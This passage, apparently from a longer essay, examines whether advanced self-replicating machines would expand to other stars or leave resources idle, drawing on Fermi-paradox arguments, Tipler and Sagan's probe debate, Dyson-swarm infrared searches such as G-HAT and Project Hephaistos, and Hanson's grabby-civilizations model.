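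Haqq-Misra and colleagues' 2025 projections of the Earth's technosphere, meaning everything people have built, include futures without continued growth. These scenarios show that such futures are coherent, but counting them doesn't show how likely each one is. According to Ćirković's review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Haqq-Misra and Baum had earlier argued that rapid expansion between the stars would be unsustainable, which would leave compact civilizations that spread slowly if at all. This argument works for societies that depend on fragile ecosystems. Machines that rely on sunlight and rock would have fewer ways to ruin their own supplies, though a badly run swarm could still destroy itself.

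In *The Superintelligent Loner* (2015), Kevin Hand, a planetary scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, applies the idea of limited demand to machines. He argues that an immortal machine that can repair itself has no need to reproduce. He thinks one star system should eventually have enough matter and energy for any calculation. The machine might move once, to a small red star that will outlast the Sun, and then stay there running simulations. If it wanted to test its ideas about a black hole, it could send robots.

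The claim about calculation is too strong, because some problems can require more energy than any supply could provide. Suppose a machine searches for a secret key by trying every possibility, and each try erases one bit at 300 kelvin. All the light the Sun will emit in the next five billion years would provide enough energy to search for a key of 213 bits. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a hundred billion stars like the Sun would extend the search only to about 250 bits. This also weakens the case for expansion, since a machine that cared about such problems would gain more from a better method than from the energy of a galaxy. But for a machine that wanted to run as many simulated lives as possible, a second star would be worth about as much as the first.

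Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution*, suggests that a sufficiently advanced intellect might not need a technological civilization if it already had immortality, a perfect memory and unlimited capacity to process information. This may be true of such an intellect, but a machine needs matter and energy for its memory and processing power, so the example assumes capacities that the machine would have to build.

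### Choosing to hold back

A machine might also have a use for distant resources and still decide not to use them. One reason is the risk that its own colonies would become rivals. Suppose a machine already controls the solar system, and a colony at another star would make its position 1 per cent better. If there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the colony will return and destroy it, the machine is better off without the colony.

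Distance makes the fear of creating rivals reasonable. If a colony ten light-years away doubled its industry every year, that industry would grow about a million times larger in the 20 years the machine waited for an answer. Delay is much less of a problem within the solar system, where a signal can go to Neptune and back in about eight hours. Fear of creating rivals is therefore a better reason to stay in one system than to leave that system undeveloped. The machine might also fear that strangers will take the empty stars, which would be a reason to expand. It might respond by sending guards that lack the equipment or the freedom to build an industry, if it trusted them to stay that way.

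Respect for untouched worlds would do more to keep machines from using planets and moons than from collecting sunlight. If machines took 1 per cent of the asteroid belt and left everything else alone, they could build enough of the half-millimeter collectors described earlier to supply more than 900 million times humanity's present power use. To give up that power, a machine would have to object to collecting starlight itself, perhaps because it valued the natural look of the sky. Bennett and colleagues joke that a powerful civilization might keep a few stars shining as a public art project, which would take only a small share of its resources.

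A machine that only follows a rule against interfering has a reason never to claim Mars, but it won't stop anyone else from taking the planet apart. If the machine wants Mars preserved, it also has a reason to go there and keep miners out.

Some writers give the machine a selfish reason to leave inhabited worlds alone. Ćirković and Bradbury point out that there are so many possible computer designs that a civilization could hardly prove its own were the best. A younger civilization might find something better if left to develop in its own way. Smart similarly expects an ethical rule against sending out messages or probes, because they would push recipients toward the sender's path and make civilizations less varied. These arguments might justify sparing a planet with life and a wide region around it, but they don't apply to a lifeless system where nothing is likely to evolve.

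A machine could also hold back because it expected to learn better uses for things. Suppose an asteroid is worth 1 unit if the machine uses it now, and there is a one in ten chance that within a century it will discover a use worth 20. If using the asteroid now rules out the better use, waiting is worth

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 units,

before subtracting the cost of the delay. The same reasoning applies to doubts about goals. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilization may be unsure of its own values, and may have to settle its plan for colonization before it can resolve them. It would then make sense to leave room for other values, including those of aliens it might meet.

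An advanced machine might leave resources unused because it could later find a better use for them. This gives it good reason to use scarce or unusual material slowly, but little reason to let sunlight go uncollected, since it would have to collect the light to save it. Waiting also keeps the machine's options open only while nobody else takes the resource, such as an asteroid.

Holding a claim to a star could take very little material. An asteroid about 34 kilometers across has enough mass for a 500-tonne machine at each of a hundred billion stars, if it contains the right elements. A machine of that size might be too weak to fight off an invader, but it could build more machines from local rock when it detected the invader coming. A civilization could therefore occupy other stars even if it wanted almost nothing from them for now.

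Sandberg and colleagues say that a civilization whose wants have an upper limit could stay at home, wait for the universe to cool, and then satisfy those wants with local material. They think such civilizations might be common, but they call the strategy risky because others may be expanding.

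## What the absence of visible expansion shows

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?", meaning extraterrestrials (Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, 2018). His question matters for the forecast because other civilizations may already have built advanced machines. If such machines usually expand, and many civilizations arose before ours, astronomers should see the results around other stars, or some of the machines should have reached the solar system. So far nobody has found either.

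The inference depends on how long expansion takes compared with the time available. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart estimated that ships travelling at a tenth of light speed could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years without stopping, or in two million years with pauses to build new ships, according to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*. The disc of the Milky Way is about 10 billion years old. A civilization that started 100 million years before us, just 1 per cent of that age, would have had time for 50 crossings even with the pauses.

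### Tipler's probes and the prudent civilization

Hart wrote about colonists, but the physicist Frank Tipler considered self-copying von Neumann probes instead. Tipler allowed about 300 million years for them to explore the Milky Way, according to Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*. That is much longer than Hart allowed, but still only 3 per cent of the age of the galaxy's disc. In *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, Tipler (1981) concluded that there are no intelligent aliens.

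A key step in the argument, as Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982) summarizes it, is that the first intelligent civilization would "inevitably" colonize the universe, in person or by machine. Physics Today printed readers' replies. Tipler's answer, *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), divided the criticisms into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens.

The best-known sociological reply is Carl Sagan and William Newman's *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), which argued that machines that copy themselves without limit are too dangerous to release because their descendants could consume the galaxy. A population that began with one probe of ten million tonnes would match the mass of all the Milky Way's stars after about 100 doublings. Sagan and Newman concluded that a prudent civilization would never build interstellar von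 Neumann probes and would strictly limit self-copying machines at home.

The danger is real, but it may be a reason to build probes carefully rather than not at all. A designer could limit the number of generations, or make copying depend on permission from home, as Barlow proposed. The reply also works only if nearly every civilization holds back. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord similarly argue that self-destruction would do little to explain an empty sky if only 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves. If 1,000 civilizations each had an independent 99 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all would is about one in 23,000.

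That figure assumes that the civilizations decide independently. If the danger is as obvious as Sagan and Newman thought, a thousand civilizations might all hold back for the same reason. But governments that understood the danger of nuclear weapons built them anyway, partly because they feared their rivals would. *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, a later paper that sides with Tipler, calls the counterarguments weak but concedes that neither side clearly won.

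Tipler's argument also works only if we can be sure that no probes are here. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) points out that the argument requires both that aliens would have come and that we would have noticed them. We know that nobody has taken the planets apart to build a swarm, because they are still here after 4.5 billion years. But Barlow's explorers would use at most a handful of small bodies in each system, and we could have missed that. Astronomers have catalogued more than a million asteroids, but spacecraft have seen only a few dozen up close.

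### Many civilizations or frequent expansion

Let N be the number of civilizations that arose early enough and near enough for us to see their work, and f the fraction whose machines expand visibly. If each civilization's outcome is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no expansion is about

P = e^(−N × f).

The absence of visible expansion is therefore strong evidence against N and f both being large. It is much less useful for distinguishing the remaining possibilities, because a thousand civilizations that stay at home would look the same to us as none.

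Suppose civilizations are either common (N is 1,000) or rare (N is 0.1), and expansion is either usual (f is 90 per cent) or rare (f is one in 10,000). The table shows how an empty sky should change the views of three people who start with even odds that expansion is usual but disagree about whether civilizations are common.

| Initial chance that civilizations are common | Chance that expansion is usual, before looking | After seeing an empty sky |
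|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% |

The absence of visible expansion lowers the estimate in every row, but by a large amount only for someone who was already confident that civilizations are common.

### What a Dyson swarm would look like

A swarm that catches a tenth of its star's light makes the star look 10 per cent dimmer. The dimming is easy to miss, since dust or a small error in the star's distance has the same effect. The swarm's waste heat is much easier to notice because stars emit little of their light in the mid-infrared. If the swarm were at 300 kelvin, a star like the Sun would look about 60 times as bright as normal at a wavelength of 12 microns.

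The researchers behind G-HAT, a search whose name is short for "Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies", describe a civilization by its energy budget. They express each part as a fraction of the starlight available. If energy does not build up inside the system, then

α + ε = γ + ν,

where α is the starlight it absorbs, ε the energy it generates in other ways, γ its waste heat and ν the energy it gets rid of in other forms, such as radio beams. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), they expect most of the energy to leave as mid-infrared radiation. A civilization that absorbs a lot of starlight can stay dark in the infrared only if it can make ν large.

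### The search of 100,000 galaxies

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith, Wright and colleagues looked for galaxies full of swarms. They used data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the entire sky in the infrared and showed about 100,000 galaxies as more than points of light. That was a thousand times as many as the only previous search had covered.

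Griffith and colleagues calculated an upper limit on γ for each galaxy by assuming that the galaxy contained no dust and that all its excess infrared light was waste heat. No galaxy had a limit above 85 per cent, and only 50 had limits above 50 per cent. The true values are probably far lower, because dust warmed by young stars or by gas falling into a black hole also glows in the infrared. NGC 4355, which has the highest limit, has a well-studied active nucleus powered by such infalling gas, and Arp 220, which has the third highest, is forming stars very rapidly.

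These limits are loose. The final catalogue includes only objects with a γ of at least 25 per cent, so it could miss a galaxy where complete swarms surrounded the stars that produce a fifth of its light. Elliptical galaxies would allow a stricter test, because they have so little dust that waste heat of a few per cent would stand out. But the color cut that Griffith and colleagues used to remove stars also removed many ellipticals.

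### Project Hephaistos

In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched for swarms around individual stars in the Milky Way. They started with about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years) and kept the 320,000 or so that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 microns. They compared each one with 220,745 models of stars with swarms. The model swarms had temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvin and caught at least a tenth of the starlight.

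About 11,000 stars fitted reasonably well to a model of a star with a swarm catching some of its light. Suazo and colleagues then removed stars in glowing clouds of dust, stars with weak signals, and stars whose images overlapped with other objects. The seven remaining candidates were all M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars. In the best-fitting models, the swarms caught between 7 and 17 per cent of the star's light.

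Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the project's third paper, examined the seven stars and added three weaker cases, labelled H, I and J. They found nothing unusual about the stars' masses, sizes or composition. The stars for which they had spectra showed no sign of youth, which would have suggested a disc of leftover dust.

The infrared light may come from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. WISE's images are blurred over about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a background galaxy can look like part of a star. Two papers from July 2026 tested this explanation. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) compared each star's position with the center of its infrared glow and searched older images and radio surveys for hidden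 galaxies. The fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reported James Webb Space Telescope observations of candidates D and E.

| Candidate | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D, E | Confirmed: Webb images show galaxies about 1 arcsecond from the stars |
| G | Confirmed: sharp radio images show an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |
| B, C | Strong: the infrared glow lines up with another object about 3 arcseconds away |
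| A | Suggestive: a radio source typical of active galaxies lies almost exactly behind the star |
| F, H, J | Ambiguous |
| I | Weak, but so is the candidate's infrared signal |

The Webb result is convincing because a swarm at the fitted temperature would orbit within about one astronomical unit of its star. At the distance of D and E, that is less than a hundredth of an arcsecond, far too close for the telescope to separate from the star. Webb detected separate objects, and their spectra place them billions of light-years away. At 15 microns, D's star supplies only about 2 per cent of the light attributed to it from WISE data. Ren and colleagues had found no clear sign of a background galaxy at D, so their failure to find one at I doesn't make I a promising candidate.

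Suazo and colleagues had thought chance alignments could explain only a few of the candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, which gives two or three alignments among the roughly 200,000 stars with infrared detections. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added its light. The same rate gives about 60 alignments among all five million stars. That number is too high, since many of the galaxies would have shown up in other images, but the original estimate was too low. Zackrisson and colleagues think faint, dusty galaxies could plausibly explain all seven original candidates.

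### Swarms that the searches would miss

Even if every candidate turns out to be a galaxy, the search will have ruled out only large, warm swarms around some of the nearest stars. It covered five million stars, at most 0.005 per cent of those in the Milky Way. The project's first paper, in 2022, covered more than 100 million stars but set only upper limits on how common swarms are. In the most favorable case, the limit was about one swarm per 100,000 stars, which would still allow a million swarms in the galaxy.

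A swarm that caught only a thousandth of a star's light would fall far below the project's threshold of a tenth. More sensitive measurements might detect its heat but not show whether it came from a swarm or from dust. Suazo and colleagues note that their model of a swarm is identical to a standard model of a thin disc of dust, and discs that reradiate less than a hundredth of their star's light occur naturally.

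The search would also miss cold swarms. A complete shell at Neptune's distance from the Sun, where computing would be most efficient in the earlier example, would radiate at 72 kelvin, below the search's minimum of 100 kelvin. Its glow would peak at about 40 microns, nearly twice the longest wavelength WISE observed. The search also used a model in which a swarm is equally dense in every direction, so it could reject a lumpy or half-built one.

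Short-lived swarms would be easy to miss because we see each star at only one moment. Suppose each of the five million stars had a swarm for 1,000 years at some random time in the past 10 billion years. The expected number visible today would be

5,000,000 × 1,000/10,000,000,000 = 0.5,

so there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none. An abandoned swarm could destroy itself much sooner than that, while an aestivating civilization might not build one for billions of years.

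*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of galaxy-sized civilizations does not rule out quiet expansion by machines, and that searching for alien artifacts in the solar system would be a better test. This is correct, but it defends only the forecast that machines would expand, not that they would use idle resources, since machines that spread this quietly would leave nearly all the starlight unused.

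### Hanson's fast-expanding civilizations

Fast expansion would also be hard to see, because the machines would arrive soon after the light that reveals them. If a civilization starts a billion light-years away and expands at 90 per cent of light speed, the first light from its expansion reaches us only about 110 million years before its machines do (ignoring the expansion of space). At 10 per cent of light speed, we would have nine billion years to notice it. An empty sky is therefore stronger evidence against slow expansion than against fast expansion.

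Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, built a model of such civilizations, which they call "grabby". A grabby civilization expands at a steady speed in every direction, visibly changes the space it controls, and stops only where it meets another one. The model is simpler than Olson's and has three parameters. The chance that a grabby civilization has appeared in a given region by time t is

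(t/k)^n,

unless another one has already taken the region.

| Parameter | Fitted to | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| n, how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time | The timing of major events in the history of life on Earth | 3 to 12, with 6 as a middle value |
| k, the timescale on which civilizations appear | Today's date, treated as a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin | Within about a factor of two |
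| s, the speed of expansion | The absence of alien regions in our sky | Within roughly 25 per cent of light speed |

The power n comes from the idea that evolution had to complete several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in a time T is proportional to T^n, so with six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life. When evolution completes all the steps in time, they tend to be evenly spaced. The Earth will probably be habitable for complex life for a total of about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. If 1.1 billion years is a typical gap between steps, there have been about four hard steps (5.4/1.1 − 1 = 3.9). Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, and using that gap instead gives about 12 steps.

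By this reasoning, humanity has appeared surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, and life on their planets would have far more time to complete the steps. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that sees an empty sky has to arise before then. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years.

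We can reasonably doubt that our early date is evidence of a deadline. Suppose ten civilizations arise by today whether or not there is a deadline, and another 990 arise later if there is none. A civilization like ours is equally likely to exist today in either case. Our date favors a deadline only if we treat ourselves as a random draw from all the civilizations that will ever exist, because without a deadline we would then have just a 1 per cent chance of being among the first ten. The doomsday argument is based on the same kind of reasoning. It concludes that humanity will end fairly soon because we are early among all the people who might ever live. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is valid.

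Alternatively, small, long-lived stars may rarely support advanced life, perhaps because of their flares. If no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years, then even with six hard steps, humanity is among roughly the first tenth of civilizations, which is not very surprising. Hanson and colleagues answer that this assumes life must follow a path like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for example, would avoid many of the problems that planets around small stars face.

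Some readers object to treating our present date as a typical starting date for civilizations that expand, because our descendants may never do so. Hanson and colleagues reply that someone on a strange planet can estimate how high they could jump, and therefore how strong the gravity is, without jumping. Their reply works if civilizations that expand arise at about the same dates as those that don't. But they use three observations to set three parameters in their model, which leaves few other observations to test it. They also assume that some civilizations expand, so the model cannot be evidence that machines would.

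Under the model, we should expect that our galaxy has ever had even one other civilization only if restraint is so widespread that fewer than about one civilization in 10,000 becomes grabby.

### An empty galaxy may be no surprise

The Fermi question seems puzzling because people often multiply their best guesses for the number of planets, the chance that life begins, the chance that it becomes intelligent and so on, and get a large number of civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that these best guesses hide how little anyone knows about some of the factors, particularly how easily life begins. When they include that uncertainty in the calculation, they find that we may well be alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe.

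A simple example shows why. Suppose someone thinks that the expected number of other civilizations in the galaxy is equally likely to be 1,000, 10, 0.1 or 0.001. The average is about 250, and if that were a firm estimate, an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But the chance of an empty galaxy is really the average of the chances in the four cases,

(e^(−1,000) + e^(−10) + e^(−0.1) + e^(−0.001))/4 = 0.48.

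This person should have given nearly even odds that nobody else was there before ever looking at the sky.

The result shows that we can explain why the galaxy looks empty without assuming that aliens restrain or destroy themselves, though it does not show that we are alone. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord add that the Fermi question gives no reason to be pessimistic about humanity's survival.

### Machines from Earth

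If civilizations are rare because life or intelligence seldom arises, the absence of visible expansion has no bearing on what machines from Earth would do, because both have already arisen here. If civilizations are common, something usually stops them from expanding visibly, but it need not be a choice by their machines. Wars or accidents might destroy most civilizations before they build advanced machines. Travel between stars might be too difficult, though machines could still develop their own solar systems. The absence of visible expansion would be evidence about machines' motives only if advanced machines were able to expand and usually declined, and even then their goals might be very different from those of machines built by people.

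The absence of visible expansion provides the least evidence about the earliest part of the forecast. From 1,000 light-years away, neither G-HAT nor Project Hephaistos would detect a solar system with thousands of asteroid mines and a swarm of solar collectors that caught a thousandth of its star's light. A confirmed swarm around another star would be much more informative than the current lack of one, because it would prove that large-scale solar collection is possible and that someone had a reason to do it.
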